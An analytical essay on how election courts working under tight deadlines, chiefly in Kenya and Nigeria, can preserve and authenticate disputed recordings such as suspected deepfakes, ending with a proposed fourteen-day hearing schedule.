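In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge who suspects a fake can postpone the trial until the experts finish. But Kenya's Supreme Court has only fourteen days to decide a presidential petition, and an Arizona court has at most twenty days, plus the length of the hearing, to decide an election contest.

Few published figures show how long a laboratory takes to authenticate a recording, but past cases give a rough idea. In California, Judge Kolakowski ruled on two crude fake videos 89 days after the hearing. J. Alex Halderman published his full analysis of Antrim County's election computer 110 days after a rival firm had copied the hard drive. That firm reported within a week and misread what it found. In Kenya in 2017, Kenyatta's technology witness estimated that just handing over the records the petitioners wanted would take two weeks.

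A forty-second clip takes much less work to examine than a hard drive. An expert could probably test a detector on clones of the returning officer's voice in two or three days. Finding the phone that made the clip could take weeks, especially if the court needs records from a company abroad. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, warn that many state-court litigants will not have access to an expert, and that experts will add delay and cost.

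### Stopping deletions and finding out what is disputed

Some evidence is lost within days or weeks. WhatsApp users can set messages to disappear after 24 hours or a week, and a full server log may discard its oldest entries, as one did in Antrim County. In India, officials may destroy most polling-station video after 45 days. On the day of filing, a judge can order the parties to switch off automatic deletion, keep their phones, and set aside ballots, logs and camera recordings, even before knowing whether any of it matters. Lawyers should not wait for the order, and FindLaw advises them to keep original devices and unconverted files from the start.

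Evidence is harder to preserve when officials need the equipment again. Nigeria's election commission used handheld devices in the presidential election of 25 February 2023 to check voters' fingerprints and faces and to photograph result forms. It needed the same devices for state elections two weeks later. The losing candidates wanted to inspect them first, but the Court of Appeal let the commission reset them after backing up the data. A backup keeps the copied files but not deleted files or traces of tampering on the device. Setting aside a few hundred of the more than 170,000 devices, chosen at random, would have preserved some of that evidence.

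The judge also needs to know early which items the parties will call fake. *Deepfakes in Court* gives its advice on this through an invented lawsuit. On 4 August 2028, three months before a US presidential election, a candidate, Connie, sues her opponent, Eric, and a social media company. She says they spread fake videos of her with a Chinese embassy official and of her supporters stuffing ballot boxes. She also has a leaked recording in which the company's chief executive seems to tell Eric that the videos are working. Eric says the videos are real and the recording is a deepfake.

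The article recommends that the judge ask both sides at the first conference which recordings they will challenge. The judge should then set a deadline for gathering evidence about those recordings and hold a separate hearing on authenticity well before the trial. But in a US federal case the parties must confer at least 21 days before that first conference, unless the judge orders otherwise, and a Kenyan presidential petition would be over by the time the conference took place.

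England's civil procedure rules offer a shorter route. Under rule 32.19, the court treats a party as accepting that a disclosed document is authentic unless the party serves a notice requiring proof. New Law Journal (2025) reports that Ian Gascoigne, of the legal publisher LexisNexis, advises using this rule against suspected fakes and demanding earlier drafts where appropriate. The rule allows at least seven days for the notice, which is half the time allowed for a Kenyan petition, so an election court would have to cut this to about 48 hours. The notice should state what the party thinks is wrong, for example that AI made the recording, somebody cut it, or it shows a different day. However, an election court should not treat silence as binding, because a false recording that a careless lawyer failed to challenge would harm voters.

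### Getting the file and asking the expert the right question

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, helped write two bench cards, short lists of questions for judges to use during a hearing. One is for evidence that a party openly made or enhanced with AI, and the other is for items that an opponent suspects are fake. According to NCSC's *AI-generated evidence*, the questions cover an item's source, chain of custody, metadata and verification. The card for suspected fakes has nine questions, including who edited the item and how the party got it, according to BGR's *AI Generated Evidence Is Finding Its Way Into Courtrooms*.

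*Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) reports an even shorter test from Maura Grossman. She suggests that judges ask whether the evidence looks suspiciously convenient, whether the original file or device is missing, and whether the party's excuse for its absence is convoluted or hard to believe. For the returning officer's clip, the first two answers are yes whether a forger made it or a frightened clerk recorded it, so they are good reasons to investigate but poor evidence of forgery. The explanation for the missing phone is more revealing, particularly if it changes when the judge asks for details.

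The judge should order the candidate to produce the phone that received the clip, with the message still on it, rather than a copy forwarded to a lawyer. Forwarding the clip may compress it again, and the original message shows who sent it and when. The court can then make the same order against the sender. If each order takes two days, a fourteen-day case leaves time for perhaps three or four, which may not be enough to reach the person who made the recording.

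Before the deadline, a court can have a neutral expert examine the file. According to *Deepfakes in Court*, American judges rarely appoint one because the cost is usually prohibitive and courts have no money for it. Judges are then left with experts paid to argue for each side, on a subject the judges may not understand. The article suggests that judges tell the experts in advance what to address, collect their materials early, and consider a "science day", an informal session at which experts explain the technology. An election court could hold that session, choose its experts and agree their fees before polling day.

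The parties can agree on the expert's questions. The most useful first question is whether any test on this copy could distinguish the officer's real voice from a clone, which an expert can often answer within a day or two. If the answer is no, the judge can stop the examination and spend the remaining time on witnesses and ballots.

### A short hearing, and a recount that may replace it

Much of the evidence that could decide authenticity is not technical. In the invented lawsuit, location data put the tipster's phone near both men when somebody apparently recorded them, which suggests the conversation was possible. Eric could answer with an alibi showing that it was impossible. The article's extreme example is that one of the speakers was in surgery at the time.

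Judges can also question the person whose voice is on a recording. In *Huang v Tesla*, a California fatal-crash case, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about them under oath, and Runyon reports that the court rejected the challenge because it rested on a vague possibility. Erica Yew, a California judge, advises courts to order people to appear in person when necessary. Kenya's Supreme Court normally decides presidential petitions on affidavits, so nobody would cross-examine the returning officer. Half a day of live evidence would be worth the time for a recording that might decide the case.

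American judges hold early hearings on recordings mainly to keep doubtful ones away from jurors. Where judges decide the facts, an early hearing mainly helps the parties learn whether they need other evidence while there is still time to get it.

A recount can make the hearing unnecessary, so it should start before anyone knows whether the clip is real. In 2022 the Kenyan registrar's staff recounted the ballots from 47 polling stations during a 48-hour scrutiny. In 2017 the court ordered a scrutiny on the tenth day and had the reports on the eleventh. A recount helps less when the complaint is that officials turned voters away, because those votes were never cast.

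### Nigeria: 21 days for the petitioner and 180 for the court

Nigeria's 2023 presidential petitions show how strict procedure can keep digital evidence out before a court considers whether it is authentic. The electoral commission declared Bola Tinubu the winner with about 8.8 million votes, ahead of Atiku Abubakar with 7 million and Peter Obi with 6.1 million. It had promised to upload photographs of the result forms to a public website on election day, but the presidential results appeared late, which it blamed on a technical fault.

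Atiku and Obi filed separate petitions. Nigeria's Constitution allows 21 days from the declaration of the result to file and gives the court 180 days to decide. On 6 September 2023 the judges rejected the testimony and exhibits of 10 of Obi's 13 witnesses, according to allAfrica, and of 15 of Atiku's 27, according to 21st Century Chronicle.

Obi's ten rejected witnesses included an Amazon Web Services engineer, who testified that the company's systems had not failed on election day. They also included a mathematics professor who had analysed thousands of blurred result images from the website, and a television reporter who had brought recordings of commission officials. According to Sunrise's *Court rejects 10 out of 13 witnesses presented by Obi*, Obi's side had filed only three witnesses' statements with the petition and the rest after the hearing began. The judges held that every statement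 had to accompany the petition.

The ten had appeared under subpoena, a court order to testify. Obi argued that they were therefore the court's own witnesses and that the filing rule did not apply to them. PLAC's *Paragraph 42*, an annotation of the election statute by a Nigerian non-profit, records that the judges called this misconceived. Obi's side had asked for the subpoenas, so the witnesses were Obi's. On 26 October the Supreme Court upheld the exclusions in both cases. hbriefs' *Atiku, PDP v INEC, Tinubu, APC* (2023) quotes the court's reasoning that the Constitution and the election statute together set the time limit for witnesses' statements.

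A petitioner cannot subpoena anyone until there is a petition, and an unwilling witness has no reason to sign a statement before then. The rule that witness statements must accompany the petition is therefore hardest on petitioners when someone else holds the evidence, as is usually the case with server records and official video. The rule has a fair purpose, because respondents need time to prepare. When Atiku's lawyer tried to call subpoenaed witnesses in June, the other side insisted on reading their statements first, allAfrica reported. The lawyer then asked for an adjournment until that Thursday. With months left in the case, a short adjournment would have met the objection.

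The excluded evidence might not have changed the outcome. The judges held that the law did not require officials to send results electronically to the collation system, so proof that the website had not failed would not have shown a breach. Not every court applied the filing rule. Legalpedia reports that in the Kano State governorship dispute, two lower courts invalidated 165,616 votes, relying on a subpoenaed expert whose statement had not been filed with the petition. The Supreme Court restored the declared winner in January 2024.

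Nigeria replaced its election statute in February 2026. The Guardian Nigeria's *Electoral Act 2026* explains that the new Act overrides a Supreme Court ruling that the results website was only for public viewing. The Act also requires electronic transmission, but allows an exception without defining its conditions. OAL, a law firm, notes that the Act sets no time limit for the upload. Officials could therefore send an image hours after the party agents who watched the count have left, so those agents could not vouch for it.

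The law on late witnesses has probably not changed, because the Supreme Court relied partly on the Constitution's 21-day limit, which an ordinary statute cannot alter. SimmonsCooper Partners (2026), another law firm, expects petitioners to use documents and witnesses as before. *2027* (Ajayi, 2026) reports that in November the commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, urged judges preparing for the 2027 petitions to avoid technicalities and scrutinise electronic evidence rigorously. In 2023 the commission was a respondent in the cases where technical objections succeeded.

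### The returning officer's clip in fourteen days

Suppose the losing candidate relies on the clip in a petition with Kenya's fourteen-day limit. A colleague says the voice is the officer's, the officer denies speaking the words, and nobody has the phone that made the recording. The judges would have to demand some answers sooner than Kenya's present rules require:

| Day | What the court does |
|---|---|
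| 1 | Orders everyone involved to preserve phones, chats, ballots, forms and camera recordings. Orders the candidate to hand in the phone that received the clip, have the file hashed and name the sender |
| 3 | Receives the officer's sworn account of what they deny and where they were during the count. Orders the sender to produce their phone. Appoints the expert and starts a recount at the polling stations named in the clip |
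| 7 | Receives the recount and the expert's answer on whether any test could help. Decides whether the clip still matters |
| 10 | Hears the officer, the colleague, the staff who would have received the order and, if useful, the expert, all in person |
| 14 | Gives judgment |

The most important decision comes on day 7. If the ballots match the forms at every station named in the clip, nobody changed those figures, whether or not the officer gave the order. In a national election, the judges could then drop the clip and cancel the day 10 hearing. If the ballots and forms differ, the recount supplies the correct figures, and the court can use them instead of the clip to decide whether the errors affected the result. The clip would then matter mainly for working out who was responsible.

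The case is difficult if somebody has broken the seals or lost the ballots. The judges could then require the commission, which had custody of the boxes, to explain, and the breach or loss might be stronger evidence for the petitioner than the clip.

If authenticity is still unsettled on day 14, the court should say that the candidate has not proved the clip genuine. It should not call the clip fake, because a lack of proof that it is genuine does not show that it is fake, and a guilty officer could quote the judgment for years. The judges can explain what evidence they would have needed, such as the original phone, and pass the file and its hash to the police, who have months to look for the phone. But nothing the police find can reopen a Kenyan presidential petition, because the court's decision is final.

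In India, a corrupt practice can void an election even without proof that it changed the result. A judge there could wait for the phone that made a disputed recording, because the law asks High Courts only to try to finish election trials within six months.

### Do short deadlines favour the declared winner?

The declared winner keeps the office unless the petitioner proves a case, so delays in getting records help the winner. The election commission usually holds those records and may be slow to produce them. Obi accused the commission's chairman of evading a subpoena to testify and produce election materials, according to allAfrica's *Stop looking for who to blame, INEC fires back*. Okonkwo, a critic of the Nigerian ruling, argues that the 21-day rule for subpoenaed witnesses threatens any future presidential petition.

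Longer cases do not necessarily help the petitioner, however. Tinubu took office on 29 May 2023, 100 days before the petition court ruled. Arjun Khotkar's five-year term in Maharashtra had ended by the time India's Supreme Court upheld the decision voiding his election. In the invented American lawsuit, delay benefits Eric's campaign, so he has less reason than Connie to hurry. Nigerian courts have 180 days and have never annulled a presidential election, while Kenya's judges annulled one within 14 days. Two countries cannot prove much about deadlines, but they suggest that the total time matters less than how early the petitioner can get the other side's records.

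Courts can therefore reduce the winner's advantage without needing more time overall. They can let petitioners file late evidence if it comes from records that a respondent held, and give the respondent a day or two to answer. They can also draw an adverse inference when a commission misses a deadline for handing over records, if the deadline was realistic.

Kenya's Constitution sets a fourteen-day limit, and the Supreme Court's first conference, on the eighth day, leaves six days. The 21-day limit that the country's judges want would leave thirteen. Holding a short conference on the first day would also leave thirteen, and the Court could make that change before the August 2027 election without waiting for Parliament, because it makes its own procedural rules.
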